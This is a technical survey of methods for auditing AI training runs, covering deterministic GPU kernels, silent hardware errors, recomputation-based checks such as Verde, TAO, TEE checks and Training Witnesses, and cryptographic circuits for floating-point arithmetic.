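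Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't measured how much the tree method slows a complete training step. They estimate that it could add 6% to 10%, but argue that the GPUs could hide most of the delay by computing while they communicate. At the tree method's speed of 169 GB per second, a 100 MB message takes about 0.6 milliseconds, which is less than the computation time for one layer of a very large model. But the next operation in that layer needs the finished sum, so hiding the delay requires other work that is ready to run, such as a second part of the batch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also propose a custom all-reduce program with a fixed order for eight GPUs, which could avoid the delay because the message sizes and connections never change during a run.

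Even when the order of summation is fixed, eight GPUs give different bits from four. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) divided the language model Qwen3-8B among four GPUs instead of two. Its predicted next token changed 18 times as often in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in BF16. Repeating the two-GPU training run in either format reproduced it bit for bit. An auditor with fewer GPUs than the trainer would therefore have to imitate how the trainer divided the work, including the order in which the GPUs combined their sums.

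### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel, a program that runs on a GPU, is batch-invariant if its output for a given text does not depend on the batch size. Ordinary kernels, such as those in cuBLAS, are not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* addressed this by using one matrix-multiplication method for all batch sizes and a fixed way of splitting attention.

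The early versions were slow. Rhyner and colleagues reported that they took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as normal inference. On the hardware used for *LLM-42* (2026), cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion. One user's request for deterministic output could also slow down everyone else in the same batch, cutting total throughput by 56%.

Better engineering has reduced the overhead of removing run-to-run differences. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut it from about 61.5% to 34%. *Detent* (2026) keeps information about the batch away from the software that selects kernels, and reports nearly normal speed and a trainer that matches the text-generating engine bit for bit. This match is important in reinforcement learning, where one program generates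 text and another trains the model on it. If the two programs round differently, the model effectively trains on text from a slightly different model.

Batch invariance would let an auditor recompute the forward pass for one document without the rest of the batch. The auditor would still need every token in the batch to recompute the weight gradients, because each entry of XᵀG is a sum over all of them. Processing the tokens in smaller groups can change the order of addition.

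### DeepSeek's deterministic training kernels

In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes bitwise determinism as a design goal for a frontier model's training software. It wanted training to be reproducible, and it wanted pretraining, later training stages and inference to produce the same bits. To achieve this, it replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most cases.

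The remaining problems were mainly in the backward pass. For attention, DeepSeek gives each processing unit a separate buffer for its gradients and adds the buffers in a fixed order. This avoids atomic additions but uses extra memory.

The model also sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, on different GPUs. When several GPUs wrote to the same buffer at once, their data could land in a different order each time. DeepSeek now works out the order of the tokens in advance and separates the buffers. One matrix multiplication with only 24 outputs still needs split-K to run fast enough, so its kernel stores the partial sums separately and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

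To combine the experts' gradients across GPUs, DeepSeek rounds them to BF16, exchanges them, and then has each GPU add its share locally in FP32. Adding them this way is meant to improve accuracy, but it also means that an ordinary program on one GPU controls the order of the sum. The rounding is stochastic, which means that each number is rounded up or down at random, with odds that depend on its distance to each neighbouring BF16 value. To reproduce the result, an auditor would need the state of the random number generator as well as the order of addition.

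DeepSeek describes the overall loss of performance as minimal. Its work is evidence that a frontier developer wants such a system and can build one, but it doesn't yet show that an auditor can reproduce the run, because DeepSeek reports no rerun by an outside party.

Developers have their own reasons to make training deterministic. If a run goes wrong, engineers can repeat the step exactly and look for the cause. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use bitwise comparisons to find bugs and hardware glitches in production training at ByteDance. They point out that comparing only the loss of two runs gives a noisy signal that does little to show where the runs diverged. Some developers may therefore already accept much of the overhead of an exact audit.

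### Training that gives the same bits on different chips

Some newer systems also reproduce results across GPU layouts or chip makers. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes the first complete training run of this kind. The developers trained a language model with a library of operations that give identical bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. They published the data, the code and a snapshot every 100 steps. The main matrix multiplications, which use 8-bit integers, ran several times slower than ordinary BF16 ones. Partly for this reason, the model was trained on about a tenth as many tokens as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it scored lower on benchmarks.

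CertiSum, a system by Rhyner and colleagues, gets the same property with less overhead for MXFP4. In this format, each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale, and each number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6 times that scale. Doubling these multiples gives whole numbers from −12 to 12, so the product of any two is at most 144 in magnitude. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. If all the blocks have the same scale, the GPU can therefore add more than 116,000 such products in any order without rounding.

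Real blocks have different scales, so the software has to check. It expresses the products as whole-number multiples of a common small unit, and it tests whether

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ| < 2²⁴

If so, no partial sum needs rounding, whatever the order of addition. CertiSum collects a few statistics about each row when it converts the numbers to MXFP4 and uses them to calculate an upper limit for this sum, which avoids computing the sum itself for every output. If the limit is too high, CertiSum tries a more precise test or recomputes the output exactly.

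On web text, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication outputs needed no more than 24 bits. The test rarely succeeds for attention and weight gradients, so CertiSum sends attention and nearly all weight-gradient multiplications to slower, exact kernels. Training Qwen3-8B for 200 steps then produced identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and on AMD GPUs with the work divided differently.

The table compares these systems with Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library, using Rhyner and colleagues' survey of the field.

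| System | Same bits on a rerun | With a different division of work | On other makers' chips | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Yes | No | No | 2% |
| Batch-invariant kernels (inference) | Yes | Batch size only | Not addressed | 1.6–2.1 times normal running time |
| OPEN-1B | Yes | Claimed, but no test reported | Yes | 5.2–6.8 times BF16 running time |
| CertiSum | Yes | Yes | AMD and NVIDIA | 11.8–60.5% over ordinary MXFP4 |

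CertiSum's overhead figures are for larger inputs; on smaller ones the overhead reached 77.3%. In the larger tests, CertiSum still trained up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary BF16 because 4-bit arithmetic is fast. Two hundred steps are few compared with a real run, but the argument for exactness doesn't depend on the length of the run.

Sums that need no rounding would also help with cryptographic proofs. Whole numbers add exactly in a finite field, as they do in CertiSum, so a proof of such a sum would not have to model the tensor core's truncation. The proof would still have to cover the final rounding, the conversion to MXFP4 and operations such as exponentials.

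### Silent hardware errors

A fully deterministic program can still give different results if a chip returns a wrong value without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. The effect depends on which bit changes. In a BF16 number equal to 1, flipping the last mantissa bit gives 1.0078125, while flipping the first exponent bit gives infinity. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into training on a single GPU and warns that even isolated errors can disrupt learning or degrade the model.

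Estimates of the error rate differ widely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which gives 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. They take the rate from 2021 studies by Meta and Google, but according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), those studies observed CPUs rather than GPUs.

Observed GPU errors are rarer. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's record of 54 days of Llama 3 training on about 16,000 H100s, in which silent corruption caused six unplanned interruptions. That is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about three in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. But Meta could count only errors that someone noticed, so the true rate may be much higher. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini, but this can't be converted to a rate per chip-hour without the number of chips.

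Even a few hardware errors can make an honest trainer fail an exact check. If a GPU returns a wrong value during an honest step and the trainer commits to the resulting weights, an auditor who later reruns that step on healthy hardware will get different weights. A cryptographic proof would also fail, because the declared computation does not produce the committed weights.

The chance of a false alarm depends on the error rate and on how much training the auditor recomputes at once. The table assumes a run of 100,000 steps with errors at random places. The third column assumes the auditor starts each check from the weights committed just before that step. The last column assumes the auditor has snapshots only every 100 steps, so one error makes the whole segment fail the check.

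| Errors in the run | Share of steps affected | Chance that 300 checks of single steps hit an error | Chance that one 100-step segment contains an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 26% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 95% | 63% |

Frequent commitments help because they keep an error in one step from affecting later checks. The next step starts from the wrong weights, but it passes if the GPU processes them correctly.

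The auditor should first repeat a failed check on other GPUs, in case the error was in the audit itself. If the new results all match each other but not the trainer's record, the record is wrong, though the auditor still doesn't know whether the cause was a fault, a software bug or cheating.

The trainer can prevent some of these cases by repeating steps on different GPUs during the run and restoring an earlier snapshot when the bits differ. Repeating every step would double the computation. Repeating 1% of them would catch only about 1% of isolated errors, but it could find defective chips that repeatedly produce errors. *LLM-PRISM* notes that heavy training workloads can expose defects that factory tests miss.

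The auditor could also allow a limited number of failed steps. But estimates range from three to 1,000 errors per run, so a low limit might reject an honest trainer and a high one could let a cheater alter 1% of the steps. The auditor can make cheating harder by asking where each error happened. If the trainer has committed to the intermediate results, it can identify the operation that went wrong, and the auditor can require the rest of the step to follow exactly from the faulty value. The trainer then couldn't excuse an undeclared batch as a hardware error, because the step's inputs would have to match the committed data, but it could still try to disguise a deliberate change to a gradient as a fault.

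Real faults may leave recognisable patterns. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU and found that wrong values tend to line up with the groups of threads that run together. An auditor could compare a suspicious error with such patterns, or test the GPU that produced it. But a cheater who knows the patterns could imitate them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave a reliable test as an open problem, and say it would first require measuring how current chips fail.

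## Audits that recompute the training: what the trials showed

An auditor who has the data, the program and the trainer's committed snapshots can check what a GPU actually computed by rerunning the training. The main difficulty is that different machines can give slightly different results even when the training was run honestly. Some systems force both parties to produce identical bits, some accept small differences, and one imitates the original chip in software. Another avoids the problem by repeating steps on the trainer's own GPUs.

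### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a trainer and an auditor run the same program for a million steps and end up with different weights. A judge who can't repeat the whole run can find where they diverged by binary search. Each party hashes its weights after every step and commits to the hashes in a Merkle tree. The judge compares their hashes for step 500,000. If the hashes match, the parties diverged in the second half of the run, and otherwise in the first half. After about 20 such comparisons, the judge has found a single step where the parties agree on the weights before it but not after it. The judge then repeats that step to see who is wrong.

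*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* takes this procedure from earlier work on blockchains. It is "optimistic" because nobody checks anything until a client becomes suspicious and hires an auditor. A trainer who does not reveal a requested hash in time fails the audit. The search also protects the trainer, because an auditor must support an accusation with a step that the judge can repeat. The search saves the judge work, but the auditor must still repeat the whole run to have anything to compare.

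The search works only if honest parties get bit-for-bit identical results. If their GPUs round differently, their results may not match after the first step, and the search then leads the judge to a step where nobody cheated.

### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's solution is to compute in a higher precision than the model needs. For an FP32 model, the trainer computes each layer in 64-bit floating point (FP64) and rounds the output to FP32. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes only the last bits of the FP64 result, and rounding usually removes the difference. Rounding fails to remove it when the two parties' results fall on opposite sides of the halfway point between two adjacent FP32 values.

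If the trainer gets 6.4999 and the auditor gets 6.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives the trainer 6 and the auditor 7. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor does the same and gets 6. But copying every rounding direction would create new errors. If the trainer gets 7.0001 and the auditor gets 6.9999, both would normally round to 7. The trainer gets there by rounding down, so an auditor who copied that direction would get 6. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values near a halfway point and marks the rest "ignore".

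Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU (A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti). With the log, every pair of GPUs produced identical weights, which rounding alone failed to achieve. The researchers also had to change how the program drew random numbers, because the same seed gave different numbers on different GPUs when the program requested more than 40,960 at once.

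| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Size of the compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Roundings the auditor had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |

The log would be a serious obstacle for a large model because it grows with the number of layer outputs. Each GPT-2 batch had only 512 tokens, and the log took up about 39 kilobytes per token, so a batch of a million tokens would need about 39 GB per step, even for this small model. Almost all of the log is unnecessary. For ResNet-50, the auditor needed only about 25 of the roughly 456 million entries per step. Rounding to 27 bits instead of 32 removed the need for corrections in these tests, but a value could still land near a halfway point.

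The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If n values fall near halfway points, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ sets of rounding decisions and keep the model it likes best. This freedom appears small, since switching GPUs moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, while changing the order of the training data moved them by 133. But under the published correction rule, the auditor follows a logged direction whenever its own rounding went the other way, without checking that its value was near a halfway point. A trainer could therefore make the auditor round a value to the farther of the two neighboring FP32 numbers, even when the value is not close to halfway between them. The auditor can prevent this with one extra comparison.

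### Verde and a fixed order of addition

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) fixes the order of addition instead. Its library, RepOps, computes many entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds the products for each entry one at a time, from first to last. Any GPU that follows IEEE 754 therefore produces the same bits, and the trainer doesn't need a rounding log. The table compares RepOps's speed with that of ordinary FP32 programs.

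| Task | GPU | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 1B | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Training Llama 1B | T4 | 374% |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |
| Training DistilBERT | T4 | 258% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 8B with LoRA | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

In Verde, a client hires at least two trainers to do the same job, and a referee with little computing power settles any dispute. If at least one trainer is honest, the client gets the correct model. If all of them submit the same false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. With two trainers, the Llama 1B run on an A100 takes about 3.3 times as much compute as a single ordinary run.

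Arun and colleagues also reduce the hashing needed for the search. Hashing an 8-billion-parameter model with its optimiser state takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor, so hashing after every step would be slow. The trainers instead save a few snapshots and add more only where they disagree. In an 8,000-step run, they might save a snapshot every 400 steps. After a dispute, they would repeat the disputed 400 steps with a snapshot every 20, then repeat the disputed 20 with a snapshot after every step. In total, they would repeat 420 steps, about 5% of the run.

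The search then continues inside the disputed step. Each trainer lists the operations in order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. If the trainers name different operations, the referee consults the model's specification. If they name different inputs, the referee traces where the input came from. The referee has to compute the operation itself only if the trainers agree on the operation and its inputs but not on its output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

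RepOps currently supports only FP32 and a single GPU. Large training runs use tensor cores with shorter number formats, and laboratory tests show that tensor cores don't follow IEEE rounding and add products in groups that vary between hardware generations. Fixing the order of addition in software would not remove those differences. A developer who gave up tensor cores to use RepOps would also lose far more speed than the table shows, because the table's baseline is FP32.

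Arun and colleagues criticise the rounding log because nothing guarantees that differences will stay within the extra bits. The objection is fair, but both systems have a larger limitation. The trainer has to adopt the special arithmetic before training starts, so neither system can audit a model already trained in the usual way.

### A tolerance for each operation

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, let each party use ordinary GPU programs and set a tolerance for each operation. They use two kinds of limit. The first comes from the theory of rounding. For a sum of n terms in FP32, the error is at most

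γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ ≈ n × 2⁻²⁴

For 4,000 terms, γ is about 0.00024. A statistical version of this limit is about 16 times tighter and holds with more than 99.9% probability. To set the second kind of limit, the researchers ran 50 inputs per model on different GPUs, recorded the largest differences for each operation and tripled them. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

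A dispute again narrows to one operation. The provider splits the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the measured limits. Both sides accept the earlier outputs, including any small errors in them, as the inputs to the disputed part. They repeat this until one operation is left, and the challenger can then check its output against the theoretical limit. If the output is within that limit, a committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the output is also within the tighter measured limit.

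The tolerance worked well in tests of inference. The attackers knew all the limits and used an optimiser to change intermediate values, trying to make the model pick a different answer. No attack on any of the three models succeeded under the measured limits, even after the researchers tripled those limits. The statistical version of the theoretical limit let through up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, a language model. The worst-case limit, which has the firmest mathematical guarantee, was much weaker and let through up to 58.6% of attacks on BERT-large, a text classifier.

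None of 1,000 honest inputs triggered a dispute, so the false dispute rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A training run of 100,000 steps could still have up to 300 false disputes at that rate. The tests also did not cover errors that build up during training. Every inference starts from the same committed weights, so a tolerated error affects only one answer. In training, the error carries into the next step's starting weights, and a trainer could push the weights in the same direction thousands of times, as happened in the false histories used in the attack experiments.

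### A trusted processor that keeps a running total

In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) address this accumulation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of an ordinary processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine and can sign evidence of which program it ran. The TEE keeps and updates the official copy of the weights, while an untrusted GPU computes the gradients.

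The system is designed for differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person. The GPU scales down each example's gradient if it is longer than a fixed limit C, then averages the results. The TEE adds random noise. A company might want to cheat because the noise makes the model less accurate.

After the GPU submits a gradient, the TEE secretly selects it for recomputation with a probability of 10%, so the GPU can't predict which steps will be checked. An honest GPU's gradient usually differs very little from the TEE's, but on rare steps the difference is ten times larger, so no single tolerance suits both kinds of step. The larger differences often occur because the length of an example's gradient is almost exactly C.

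Ge and colleagues use a tight tolerance with a second check. If the difference is small, the TEE accepts the result and adds the difference to a running total. If it is larger, the TEE recomputes the step in FP64, accepts the result if it is close to the FP64 value, and counts how often this happens. The TEE stops the run if a result fails the FP64 comparison, or if the total or the count gets too high.

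This limits the total damage from small deviations. When fine-tuning GPT-2 models, a run has at most a 5% chance of passing with hidden deviations that add up to more than 9.5 times C. In the researchers' tests, a deviation of C moved the model about as far as one completely forged step, so 9.5 times C is equivalent to roughly ten forged steps. For forgeries outside the tolerance, the chance of detection after M forged steps is 1 − 0.9ᴹ, which is 99.5% for 50 steps.

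They accept a lower chance of catching fewer than 50 forged steps because, in their experiments, 50 steps improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on most tasks. That reasoning applies to a company that wants a more accurate model, but they did not test backdoors, which might need fewer steps. Their theorem also shows that, in the worst case, a few forged steps aimed at one person could weaken the privacy guarantee hundreds of times over.

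The checks added 4.4% to 14.9% to the running time for language tasks. Training entirely inside the TEE would take 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU, so rechecking a tenth of the steps keeps the trusted processor busy for most of the run. Rechecking 15% of the steps raised the overhead to as much as 30%. These tests used one GPU and models of up to about 350 million parameters. A large run would need many more trusted processors to keep up.

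The auditor has to calibrate the limits for each combination of GPU and processor. The researchers aimed for a false alarm in at most one honest run in a thousand. They tested this on only one new run, of a RoBERTa model, where the risk was far lower. They have no such test for GPT-2. The limits on the total and the count also need adjusting for longer runs, because differences accumulate in honest runs too.

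### Emulating the original chip

Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of an NVIDIA GPU's output, for GPU runs without special determinism settings. It combines published models of tensor cores with the order in which the software adds numbers. The GPU's approximate exponential can differ from the correctly rounded value by two units in the last place, so Cankaya ran the instruction on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4 GB table. The program also reproduces compiler optimisations, such as merging a multiplication and an addition so that they round once instead of twice.

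Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen 3 4B, a language model with 36 layers, each containing an attention block and a feed-forward block. The emulator matched the feed-forward block bit for bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On an A100, it also matched all 71 million values recorded in the attention block for a text of 4,000 tokens. It matched a full forward pass through all the layers on an A100 as well.

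These feed-forward and attention tests used matrix programs from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library. To also imitate the closed cuBLAS library, Cankaya catalogued which program cuBLAS selects for each matrix shape, because using the wrong program can change the results. On an L40 with 256 tokens, CUTLASS and cuBLAS disagreed on 71% of the entries in one multiplication. The catalogue worked except for short texts on the H100, where cuBLAS sometimes uses a proprietary program that the emulator can't imitate. With 100 tokens, the emulator got 37.9% of the entries in the same multiplication wrong.

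To use the emulator, an auditor needs the exact weights and the settings that Cankaya held fixed so that repeated runs would match exactly: the GPU model, the software versions (including any custom programs), the split across GPUs and the batch size for each forward pass.

Requiring an exact match can expose changes that a tolerance would hide. Cankaya replayed A100 computations on an H100 and compared the effects of various changes with the normal difference between the two chips. Using a different attention program produced a difference 10.5 times the normal one, which an auditor could detect. Using a different batch size produced a difference 1.08 times the normal one, which is indistinguishable from hardware noise. A provider could therefore process extra, undeclared texts without exceeding a tolerance based on that noise.

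Emulation is slow, but an auditor needs only a small sample. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens gives a 96% chance of detecting false records if 0.1% are false. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the check would occupy three server processors for a day at normal speed, or at least 30 with emulation. The emulation estimate looks optimistic because it implies well over a trillion emulated operations per second on each processor. Badash and colleagues' tensor core emulator ran about three billion per second on a desktop chip, and a server processor is faster than that chip but not by a factor of hundreds.

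The larger limitation is that Cankaya's emulator covers only inference. It does not reproduce the backward pass, with its atomic additions, or the sums across GPUs that training needs. The forward pass accounts for about a third of the operations in a training step. An auditor could use the emulator to check the loss on a committed batch, but not the gradients or the weight update. Extending it to training would require the trainer to use deterministic programs and someone to reconstruct the order in which those programs add numbers.

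### Witnesses recorded during training

Liu and Sharma have the trainer's own machine do the recomputation. Their system, Training Witnesses, adds a recording program to the training software. At every update, it records:

- a short summary, or sketch, of the weights before and after
- a hash of the optimiser's state before and after
- hashes of the data batch

It signs each record and links it to the previous one. The data hashes also cover every short sequence of tokens, so an auditor can check whether a particular text was in the training data.

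After recording an update, the program uses a hash of the record to decide whether to replay the update. It replays about 1% of updates from the saved state and compares the results with the record. The auditor needs no GPU. It checks the chain of records, the choice of replays and their results, and confirms that the released weights match the last sketch. It needs the starting weights, the optimiser's initial state and the final model to do this.

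The sketch takes little compute because it is one matrix multiplication, R = WQ, where W is a weight matrix and Q is a fixed matrix with few columns. Some changes to W leave R unchanged, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter more entries in each affected row than Q has columns. Each replay also compares one randomly chosen weight, and this check is more likely to expose a change that affects many weights.

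This guarantee is weak for a large model. If a hidden change affects 100 of 2 billion weights, a replay has a one-in-20-million chance of picking one of them. The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and Sharma used an optimiser to try to alter a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour without changing the sketch, but the sketch detected the alteration in every result they reported.

The trials used language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. In the largest test, which split each matrix multiplication between two GPUs, the audit system increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The researchers then inserted, removed and swapped training data. When they changed as much data as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the system detected the change almost every time by replaying 1% of updates. Choi and colleagues' method, which tests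 whether a model briefly memorises its recent training data, could not reliably detect added data.

The detection rates closely matched the theory, in which m altered updates all escape detection with probability 0.99ᵐ. The chance of detection is therefore 95% for 300 altered updates but only about 10% for ten. The experiments spread the altered data evenly over the run, which helps the auditor. A trainer who could fit the undeclared data into a few updates would probably go undetected.

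Because the replay uses the same hardware, an honest trainer doesn't have to worry about differences between chips. But to save memory, the program doesn't keep the old weights and recovers them by subtracting the update from the new ones. This could cause trouble because, in floating point, subtraction doesn't always give back the original number, since the addition may have rounded part of it away. The proof that honest records always pass doesn't account for this rounding.

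The system's security depends even more on the recording program, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume the trainer can't alter or imitate it. An AI coding agent failed to forge a record in the eight hours they gave it, but they had no professional security audit. A determined company or government would have much more time and skill. The design allows a cryptographic proof to replace the disguised code, but the fast version they tested does not use one.

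### Access, hardware and false alarms

| System | Who sees the weights and data | Hardware for the check | How an honest trainer could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log | The auditor sees both | A GPU; the type can differ | The GPUs differ by more than the method allows |
| Verde | All hired trainers see both; the referee has the data and starting weights | Any GPU with standard FP32 arithmetic | A hardware fault |
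| TAO (inference) | The weights are public; challengers see the input | A GPU; the type can differ | A difference exceeds the measured limit |
| Trusted processor | Only the trainer and its TEE | A processor with a TEE, calibrated to the GPU | Honest differences exceed the limit on the total or the count |
| Cankaya's emulator (inference) | The auditor sees the weights and inputs | An ordinary processor | An unknown GPU program or an incomplete log |
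| Training Witnesses | The auditor sees the starting and final weights, and hashes of the data | The trainer's GPUs, then an ordinary processor | The replay doesn't restore the exact weights |

An auditor with a GPU of the same generation as the trainer's may not need a tolerance or special arithmetic to check the trainer's results. Cankaya found that two versions of the A100 gave identical results, as did the H100 and H200, but results differed between GPU generations. If the trainer uses deterministic software and keeps the necessary logs, an auditor with the right chips could repeat randomly chosen steps and require a bit-exact match. This is the most practical option for a large run, but none of these trials tested it at that scale. Apart from Verde's LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, the largest model in the training tests had 2.02 billion parameters and was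 trained on two GPUs.

### What recomputation proves and what it reveals

A bit-exact recomputation shows that the declared program, on the declared chip, turns one committed set of weights into the next. A proof of a fixed-point surrogate shows this only for the surrogate, which is a different program. An auditor who repeats the step bit for bit can therefore detect a trainer who secretly used FP8 instead of BF16, or who replaced a batch with one that has nearly the same effect. The auditor can also confirm an honest result that looks wrong, such as the BF16 weight that stayed at 1 in the earlier example. A recomputation that matches within a tolerance shows only that the trainer's result is close to the right one.

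Anyone can check a surrogate proof, and a valid one covers every step it includes. Recomputation convinces only the people who did it or trust those who did, and spot checks can miss a small number of false steps. Recomputation also reveals far more than a proof does, because an auditor needs the weights, the optimiser's state and the training examples in plain form to repeat a step. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a closed model would accept only auditors whom it trusts with its weights. Verde requires even more disclosure, since every trainer the client hires gets a complete copy of the job.

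The trusted processor and Training Witnesses hide the training data from the auditor, but they require trust in a chip maker or in disguised software instead of trust in the trainer. The hashes in Training Witnesses that let an auditor search for a test question could also let someone else confirm that a particular private document was in the training data.

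## Proving floating-point operations: theorems, circuits and prototypes

A cryptographic proof that followed the GPU's own arithmetic could convince an auditor who never sees the weights or the data. Most of the difficulty lies in matrix multiplication, because a shortcut for checking matrix products in exact arithmetic fails when results are rounded.

### Freivalds' check and why rounding breaks it

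Suppose a trainer claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Computing the product takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' algorithm checks it with about 3n². The auditor picks a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Computing both sides takes only matrix-vector products. For n = 16,384, a size found in very large models, the check takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than computing AB.

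Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), the auditor gets Br = (17, 23) and A(Br) = (63, 143), and Cr is also (63, 143). If the trainer had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. The check would miss this error only if the second entry of r were 0. If the auditor draws each entry of r uniformly at random from a finite field with p elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, even if just one of its entries is wrong.

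In FP16, the same check can reject a product that the machine computed correctly. FP16 numbers between 2048 and 4096 are 2 apart. Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B the rows (2048, 0) and (1, 1). The exact top-left entry of the product is 2049, which is halfway between two FP16 numbers and rounds to 2048. The correct FP16 product C therefore has the rows (2048, 1) and (1, 1). With r = (1, 1), Br is (2048, 2), and the first entry of A(Br) is 2050. The first entry of Cr is 2048 + 1, which rounds to 2048, so the check fails. Exact arithmetic on the auditor's side wouldn't help, because C already contains the rounding error and the two values would be 2050 and 2049.

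The obvious repair is a tolerance. Cao and Liu (2016), in *A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency"*, examined a cloud-computing scheme that used this check on real numbers. They showed that honest results would fail it, and that a repaired version would have to accept relative differences of up to

λ × n × s × ε

where B has n rows and s columns, ε is the machine precision and λ is a safety factor. A dishonest server can then add a small error to one entry and pass almost every time. For FP32 and a B of 16,384 by 16,384, n × s × ε is 16, so the rule would accept a value that was off by 1,600%. Real rounding errors partly cancel and are much smaller, so an auditor could find a tighter limit by experiment. But the check adds up a whole row of C before comparing anything, and a false entry would have to stand out from the rounding noise of thousands of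 honest ones.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues considered scaling the floating-point numbers up to exact integers and running Freivalds' check on those. The integers would be too large for the 31-bit field that their proof system uses, and splitting them into pieces would make each operation take about 121 times as much computation. The exact product would also differ from the GPU's rounded one, so the trainer would have to prove the rounding too. That would be manageable if the GPU rounded each entry only once, at the end, but it rounds many times during the sum, and nobody yet knows an efficient way to connect the exact sum to that chain of roundings.

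### One multiply-add as a set of equations

The alternative is to model each multiplication and addition the GPU performs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a circuit (a fixed set of equations over the finite field) that multiplies two BF16 numbers and adds the product to an FP32 running total. For example, the two numbers could be 1.5 and 2.5, and the running total 2²⁴ (16,777,216).

The trainer first splits each number into sign, exponent and mantissa. For 1.5, the exponent field is 127 and the mantissa with its leading 1 is 192, because 1.5 = 192/128. For 2.5, the corresponding values are 128 and 160. The equations confirm that these parts match the committed number, and a range check confirms that each mantissa is between 128 and 255.

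To multiply the two numbers, the circuit multiplies their mantissas, 192 × 160 = 30,720, then adds their exponents and subtracts the bias once, which gives 128. The sign of the product is s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂, which is 0 if the signs agree and 1 if they differ. The result represents 30,720/16,384 × 2 = 3.75.

The circuit aligns the two numbers by expressing them in a common unit. The size of the shift depends on secret exponents, so the proof can look up the right power of two in a table. In quarters, the product is 15 and the running total is 67,108,864, so the sum is 67,108,879.

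FP32 numbers of this size are 2 apart, or 8 quarters. The trainer therefore supplies a quotient and a remainder:

67,108,879 = 8 × 8,388,610 − 1

The remainder must lie between −4 and 4, and if it is exactly −4 or 4, the quotient must be even. These conditions express rounding to nearest, with ties to even. The new running total is 8,388,610 × 2 = 16,777,220.

Fixed-point proofs rescale with the same quotient-and-remainder trick, but only once per dot product and always with the same divisor. In floating point, the divisor depends on the size of the sum, and the trainer must repeat the procedure for every product. The circuit must also handle sums whose terms cancel and leave leading zeros.

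Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a multiply-add needs about 90 constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. The multiplication accounts for 30 to 50 of these and the addition for 40 to 60. They derived these figures from the IEEE rules and have not yet measured a working circuit. Running ordinary floating-point software inside a proof would take about 1,000 processor cycles per multiply-add, so a dedicated circuit is a large improvement. They suggest that lookup tables or a different field might reduce the constraint count to between 30 and 50.

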